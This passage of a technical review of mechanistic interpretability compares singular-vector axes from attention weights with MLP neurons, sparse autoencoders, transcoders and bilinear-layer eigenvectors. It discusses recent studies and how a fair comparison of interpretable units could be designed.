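The singular value cancels, leaving only how strongly the reader responds to the direction uᵢ. In one inhibition head, a single component scored five standard deviations above the average of the head's 64 components, and the other inhibition heads showed a similar pattern. A head that detects repeated words sent its signal to the inhibition heads mainly through two components. The method found no standout component between a head that attends to the previous token and an induction head, although these two heads are also known to interact.

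A component that scores far above the rest is good evidence that its individual axis is meaningful. Rotating the 64 write directions uᵢ within their subspace leaves the sum of ‖Mᵀuᵢ‖² unchanged, so the subspace alone doesn't determine how that sum is divided among the axes. After a random rotation, the largest score would typically be about three standard deviations above the average, even if the reader responded to only one direction. The writing head's decomposition uses no information about the reader, so a much higher score suggests that training aligned the axis with the reader.

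Merullo and colleagues then tested the channels by intervention. They measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Deleting the highest-scoring component of an inhibition head generally reduced inhibition by 7–14%, although the effect was weak for one of the four heads. Keeping only the highest-scoring component of each head lowered inhibition from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the component with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04. The axis that a matrix stretches most can therefore be nearly irrelevant to the head's effect on a later head.

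In another test, an inhibition head's whole output was replaced with a multiple of one component's write direction. Across 200 prompts, the sign of the multiple determined whether the first or second name was suppressed, regardless of which name was the right answer. The axis seems to encode a name's position rather than a particular person. Random heads and components outside the channels didn't have this effect.

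Interventions like this can mislead, because changing a direction may affect the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. To check, Merullo and colleagues copied the channel's values between nearly identical prompts with different answers. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the names and switched the answer in 35% of cases. Earlier researchers got 111.5% and 45.1% with a vector optimized for this purpose, and −8% and 0% with a baseline. A large effect doesn't rule out an abnormal route, but the singular directions came from the weights and weren't optimized to use one.

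A strong match between writer and reader doesn't show what a channel is for, or whether a given task uses it. The head with the strongest component match to the mover head was not an inhibition head, and deleting that component lowered inhibition by less than 0.01. The component may help the mover head find plausible continuations, but steering with it gave inconsistent results.

Single axes were also not enough for a harder task, in which the model had to name the one item missing from a shuffled list. With more than two items, changing one component couldn't direct the mover head to all of them. Changing three together could, and setting them according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%. The meaningful unit in this task is a three-dimensional subspace, which becomes crowded at around nine or ten items.

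*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* identifies many of the same relationships without using individual singular vectors. It sums the squared cosines of the angles between one head's write subspace and another's read subspace. In GPT-2 small, its highest scores connected heads from the indirect-object task more clearly than the whole-matrix composition score did. Rotating the axes within each subspace wouldn't change these scores, so finding that two heads communicate isn't enough to show that particular axes are meaningful.

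### Do the directions match features in the activations?

Two heads can share an axis even if it doesn't represent a single feature of the text. Franco and colleagues, whose theory gives the conditions under which QK singular vectors should line up with features, found alignment well beyond the one-feature case described earlier. In a toy model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, a head had to respond to 20 pairs of features, and all 40 features lined up with singular vectors. When a head had to respond to more pairs than it had dimensions, some features had to share singular vectors, but most singular vectors still matched a single feature.

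Franco and colleagues prove a bound on the angle between a feature and its singular vector. The bound depends on how unevenly the features are spread, which they measure by writing XXᵀ as a multiple of I + E, where the columns of X are the features. The bound is informative only if the largest singular value of E is below about 0.11. In GPT-2, using sparse autoencoder directions as stand-ins for features, they estimated values between 10 and 55, so the theorem guarantees nothing for that model. Its features may still align with their singular vectors, since toy models with similarly uneven features had an average cosine above 0.75.

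They didn't compare singular vectors with features in a real language model. Their evidence from a real model is the sparse attention decomposition, which splits a computation the head has already done into terms. This doesn't show what changes when one of the terms is missing, as an intervention would.

### What result would count

Convincing evidence would be an effect that is specific, predicted in advance, larger when the intervention is larger, and greater than the effect of rotated axes in the same subspace. If a fixed rule gives an axis that a judge labels "festivals", the test could go as follows.

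1. Write down which words and contexts the axis should affect, leaving out the words used to choose the label. Do the same for each rotated axis, using its own label.
2. Set the coordinate to several values within the range it normally takes on text, and move each rotated axis by the same distances.
3. Measure how much the predicted words change, and subtract the average change in unrelated words of similar frequency.
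4. Check that larger doses have larger effects and that reversing the direction reverses the effect.

Each rotated axis needs its own prediction because testing them all on festival words would favor the festival axis. The judge chose that label from words the axis raises, so few other directions will raise them as much. Leaving out the listed words also matters because vocabulary projection lists the words a direction should raise most, and in the last layers almost any direction will raise the words at the top of its own list.

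The p-values and the correction for testing many axes then work the same way as for counts of readable axes. Merullo and colleagues come closest to this standard. They find directions from the weights, use graded interventions and run several controls, but they don't report an intervention on rotated axes within a head's own subspace.

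## How the axes compare with neurons and learned feature dictionaries

Researchers who want units to interpret have two established alternatives to axes computed from weights. They can study MLP neurons, whose axes the architecture fixes, or train a dictionary of directions on the model's activations.

### Why the neuron axes are fixed

The neurons' axes can't be rotated the way the residual stream's can, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Rotating them changes ReLU's result, as it did for the point (1, −1) in the first example of a rotation.

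The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so training can lower the loss by making individual neurons compute something useful. No layer gives particular axes of the residual stream a comparable role, and the outlier coordinates found in the stream seem to come mostly from the optimizer.

Changing the nonlinear function can also make neurons easier to interpret. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarizes work from 2022 that replaced the usual function with x ⊙ softmax(x), which gives the most weight to the largest inputs in a layer. The share of neurons with an understandable role rose significantly in randomized, blinded ratings, and the model lost little or no performance.

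In ordinary models, though, neurons long seemed impossible to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, became the main reason to look for other units to interpret.

### The 2026 case for reading neurons directly

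In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped write some of the early papers on polysemantic neurons. In gated MLPs, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or negative, and these two signs, called poles, may have different jobs. The essay estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

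The percentages come from preliminary audits by a language model, and they depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The auditing tool also wrongly listed some of that neuron's activations as unrelated because it checked only the preceding text, when the neuron often fired just before the word "boat". For strong activations in a few smaller samples, Cammarata puts the share that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

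Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect offshoots of its original feature during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also reinterprets the most famous polysemantic neuron, which responded to cat faces and car fronts in the image model InceptionV1, as a detector of V-shapes.

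This theme could be a rationalization, since it was found after looking at the examples, but it also predicts how the neuron responds to other inputs. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture. According to IBTimes UK, Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* also reports his concern that understanding part of what a neuron does can't guarantee that nothing important is missing.

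Much of the excitement came from comparing the 90% figure with the result of a 2023 OpenAI project, also started by Cammarata, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the essay, points out that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. The earlier project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model. The closest to a fair comparison is Cammarata's re-audit of 500 random neurons from that model, which found one main meaning in about 70% of them, according to Hindustan Times. Since the network is the same, the rise from 1.7% to 70% reflects changes in tools and standards. Any reported share of "interpretable" directions, including singular vectors, therefore depends on the tools and standards used to measure it.

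*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion of 10 November, tests predictions instead of counting themes. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks on every pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later neurons it affected, and grouped these circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect.

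Language-model agents wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with random text as the comparison. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Replacing a neuron's real activations in the high range with simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. This last test is the most demanding, because the 95% accuracy would have been harder to reach against near misses than against random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

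### Judging a neuron by what it adds

A neuron that fires on two subjects may still do one thing, because whenever it fires it adds a multiple of the same vector, its column of W_out, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 23 November 2026), Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by this contribution. They translate the output vectors into words with a tool called the J-lens, and test their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

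One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs share only the name, and an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention that name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions.

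They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This supports a canonical basis that uses one rotation Q throughout the model, because a shared axis is useful only if a direction means much the same thing at different depths. Facts were spread over many neurons, so making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. Those neurons generally represented related concepts.

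*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* compares neurons with trained tools. Neurons chosen by their activating text and their outputs mostly beat keyword and similarity searches at spotting harmful text, but classifiers trained on labelled examples tended to do better still. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons and axes from a singular value decomposition are both available without training, so the axes would need to do at least as well as neurons.

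These results don't make the stream's axes redundant, since the neurons occupy a different space, but they do suggest that the stream has to carry many meaningful directions. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and a stream of 1,600 dimensions, or 192 neurons per dimension. If most of those neurons add something distinct, the stream receives many more meaningful directions than a rotation has axes.

### More features than axes

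A model uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, researchers often confuse this with having polysemantic neurons. A model could have perpendicular features, and no more of them than dimensions, but the features could still point between the neuron axes. Every neuron would then look like a mixture of features, even though an interpretable basis existed.

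A canonical-basis transformation is meant to give each feature in the residual stream its own axis. If the stream has d dimensions and at most d features, all perpendicular to one another, some rotation does this. With more than d features, no rotation can, whatever rule is used to choose it.

Three features in a plane, 120° apart, show what goes wrong:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

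If the first axis lies along f₁, the other two features share the second axis, one at each end, and both also lower the first coordinate. Someone could read the two ends separately, as Cammarata does with neuron poles, and assign one feature to each. This would miss both features when they occur together, because f₂ and f₃ sum to (−1, 0), where the second coordinate is zero.

A decomposition can't even choose between the possible axes here. If a read matrix has f₁, f₂ and f₃ as its rows, its Gram matrix is

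[[1.5, 0], [0, 1.5]]

so both singular values are the same and any pair of perpendicular axes is equally valid. The matrix has three obvious directions, but the decomposition finds none of them.

A rotation cannot give features their own axes unless their directions are orthogonal, even when there are few of them. For two features 60° apart, the best compromise puts each axis 15° outside its feature, which leaves each feature with a coordinate of 0.26 on the other's axis. Related concepts are likely to have such overlapping directions, so a rotation has trouble separating them, where a finer distinction would be useful.

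Superposition lets a model store far more features than it has dimensions, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, two random directions have a typical cosine of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. These small overlaps add up when many features are active at once, so superposition works best for sparse features.

### What a sparse autoencoder gains and loses

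A sparse autoencoder handles the three features by learning three directions. It describes the stream as

ĥ = b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + … + f_n(h)d_n,

where fᵢ(h) is now the activity of feature i, usually ReLU(eᵢᵀ(h − b) + cᵢ), and n can be many times larger than d. Training on stored activations minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁(h) + … + f_n(h)),

with the directions dᵢ held to length one. The second term penalizes using many features at once.

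Suppose the encoder and decoder both use the three directions 120° apart in the plane, with no biases. If only the first feature is present, its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns these into (1, 0, 0), which is correct. If the second and third are present together, the result is (0, 0.5, 0.5), so the autoencoder detects both at half strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel and the autoencoder detects nothing. The ReLU makes it possible to detect three features in two dimensions, whereas a linear map alone can't recover three independent numbers from two.

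A learned feature dictionary is a separate model that needs training data and reproduces the residual stream only approximately. Bushnaq warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. This was a rough extrapolation from scaling curves, but a rotation causes no such loss.

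The learned directions also depend on the training. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that teams mapping the same model got different results, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text. A singular value decomposition gives the same axes whenever the weights and the rule are the same, but those axes may still be meaningless.

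It is hard to follow a computation through an MLP using either canonical axes or autoencoder features. A change along a canonical axis generally affects many neurons at once. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that autoencoder features typically combine a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They instead train a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input using sparse features.

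### Could an axis stand for a group of features?

Defenders of singular vectors can partly answer the counting objection by arguing that an axis may capture the average of several related features. Suppose a matrix reads three features, "rain", "snow" and "hail", with a cosine of 0.6 between each pair. Its singular values are about 1.48, 0.63 and 0.63. The first axis points along the sum of the three features, at 31° from each, and "weather" would be a fair label for it.

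The differences between rain, snow and hail lie in the remaining plane, where the axes are arbitrary because the two singular values are equal. This would explain how singular vectors can give coherent word lists in a model that uses superposition, and why the lists often concern a broad subject. It also means that an axis can have a readable label even if it has merged everything a researcher wanted to tell apart. The 120° features sum to zero, so they have no average direction.

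To test whether real axes are averages of this kind, one could find the autoencoder directions most similar to each axis, check whether they share a subject, and repeat this for rotated axes in the same subspace. If the axes turned out to be averages of unrelated features, that would be evidence against the reply.

### Interference between features in the weights

Overlap affects the weights as well as the activations. If one component writes f₁ and another reads f₂, the dot product of −0.5 connects them even if the two concepts are unrelated. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such connections in a trained transformer and measured the harm they did.

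The model had one layer, a 256-dimensional stream and 2.9 million weights. The researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features for its MLP, then computed virtual weights, which are the direct connections between every pair of tokens, positions, features and output logits. This expanded the model to about 331 million weights. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the outputs favoured "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training text. Whenever that weight affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse.

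Turner and colleagues scored each virtual weight by its effect on the output probabilities. If a weight contributes the list of changes a to the logits, and p is the model's probabilities, its "effectiveness" is

½ · average over text of Var_p(a),

where Var_p is the variance weighted by p. A change in the logit of a token that is never plausible in context therefore counts for almost nothing. A separate measure, "helpfulness", is the rise in loss when they remove the weight.

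Size was a poor guide to both. The median virtual weight from "IN" was about a third as large as the largest, but its effectiveness was only one ten-thousandth of the maximum. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing weights by size raised the loss far more. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful.

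These findings matter for word lists for singular vectors because the score W_U q is a direct connection from an axis to the tokens. The tokens at the top of a list could therefore be interference that never matters on real text. Weighting the scores by their effect on actual predictions would be a useful check, though in some cases it would change little. For a feature responding to Chinese text, for example, the largest virtual weights were also helpful ones.

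Rotating the residual stream can't remove the interference. If a feature writes d and the unembedding reads it, the rotated model computes (W_U Q)(Qᵀd) = W_U d, so every virtual weight between fixed units is unchanged. Removing the interference requires different units, and better units than a transcoder's may exist. Even after the easy cuts, the remaining 15% of the expanded model is about 50 million weights, 17 times as many as the original model had. Turner and colleagues suspect that better ways of ranking the weights won't make the model much sparser, and that a different basis is more promising.

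### Bilinear layers, where the eigenvectors are exact

There is one kind of MLP for which directions computed from weights do describe the whole computation. A bilinear layer is a gated MLP without the nonlinear function on the gate:

y = W_out(W x ⊙ V x).

Let wₖ and vₖ be the k-th rows of W and V. To see how the layer computes its output along a direction u, write cₖ for the k-th entry of W_outᵀu. Then

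uᵀy = Σₖ cₖ(wₖᵀx)(vₖᵀx) = xᵀB_u x, with B_u = ½ Σₖ cₖ(wₖvₖᵀ + vₖwₖᵀ).

B_u is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors q₁, q₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and

uᵀy = λ₁(q₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(q₂ᵀx)² + …

Nothing is left out. Each term measures x along one direction, squares the result, and adds it to the output or subtracts it.

The smallest example is a single neuron that multiplies two coordinates, x₁x₂. Its matrix B is [[0, ½], [½, 0]], with eigenvalues ½ and −½ and eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. For x = (3, 1), the coordinates along these eigenvectors are 2.83 and 1.41, and their squares are 8 and 2. Weighting the squares by the eigenvalues gives ½·8 − ½·2 = 3, which matches x₁x₂. With ReLU or SiLU in the layer, no finite weighted sum of squared coordinates would give the exact output for all inputs.

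The neurons still can't rotate, but with the eigenvectors we don't need to study neurons one by one. The eigenvectors also meet the conditions for a canonical rule, because they rotate with the residual stream and moving a factor from wₖ to vₖ leaves B_u unchanged.

The counting objection is weaker here because each output direction has its own eigenvectors. Only eigenvectors of the same output have to be perpendicular, so three outputs could have f₁, f₂ and f₃ from the 120° example as their leading eigenvectors. But one rotation no longer works for the whole layer, and someone has to choose the output directions first.

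In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (ICLR 2025), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues tested the method on networks that classify handwritten digits, where the natural output directions are the ten digit scores. The leading eigenvectors for each digit, plotted as images, showed recognizable strokes, and keeping only a few per digit preserved most of the accuracy. Training from different random initial weights produced similar leading eigenvectors. In overfitted networks, the eigenvectors instead showed odd groups of pixels, which the researchers used to construct misleading images directly from the weights.

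Researchers found a circuit in a small language model that reverses sentiment, as in "not good". They used sparse autoencoder features as the layer's inputs and outputs, so the exact algebra explained how the features interacted, but the features' meanings still came from a trained dictionary. Current large models generally keep the nonlinear function in the gate, so the exact result applies only to models built without that function or converted to remove it.

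### What a fair comparison would hold constant

The published shares of readable neurons, autoencoder features and singular vectors are no more comparable than those for different rules. The methods also differ in what they offer:

| | Axes from weights | MLP neurons | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | At most d | Often several times d per layer | Chosen in advance |
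| What determines them | A rule applied to the weights | The nonlinear function | Training on activations |
| Angles between directions | 90° | Any | Any |
| Text needed to find them | None | None | A large amount |
| Exact reconstruction | Yes, of the stream | Yes, of the MLP's output | No |

A direct comparison could use the output of one MLP, because neurons, canonical axes and learned dictionaries can all describe it. The neurons supply the columns of W_out, the canonical rule supplies d axes, and an autoencoder trained on the same output supplies its dictionary.

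Each method should keep the same number of terms per token, say 50. Any full set of axes reconstructs the output perfectly, but a description with thousands of active terms is of little use to a reader. Researchers should then measure how much the model's predictions change when the reduced description replaces the real output, using random axes as the baseline. If the coordinates in a random basis follow a bell curve, keeping the largest tenth by absolute value already preserves about 44% of the output's squared length.

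Each direction should also get a description of the same length, written by the same model from the same amount of text, and the description should have to predict activity on new passages that include near misses. The positive and negative sides of an axis or neuron should be counted separately, as in Cammarata's audit. Otherwise, an axis with a different subject at each end would fail where two autoencoder features for those subjects would pass. The cutoff for weak activations should be the same for every direction, since Cammarata found that it changes the result.

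Each method also needs its own random control: rotated axes for the canonical rule, random directions for the neurons (which Tigges and colleagues included), and an autoencoder trained on an untrained model for the autoencoder features. Sampling directions in proportion to their effect on the output would keep thousands of rarely used autoencoder features from dominating the average. Researchers should also compare interventions that move the output equally far, and report the compute spent on finding the directions separately from their quality, so that readers can judge whether a dictionary is worth the compute used to train it.
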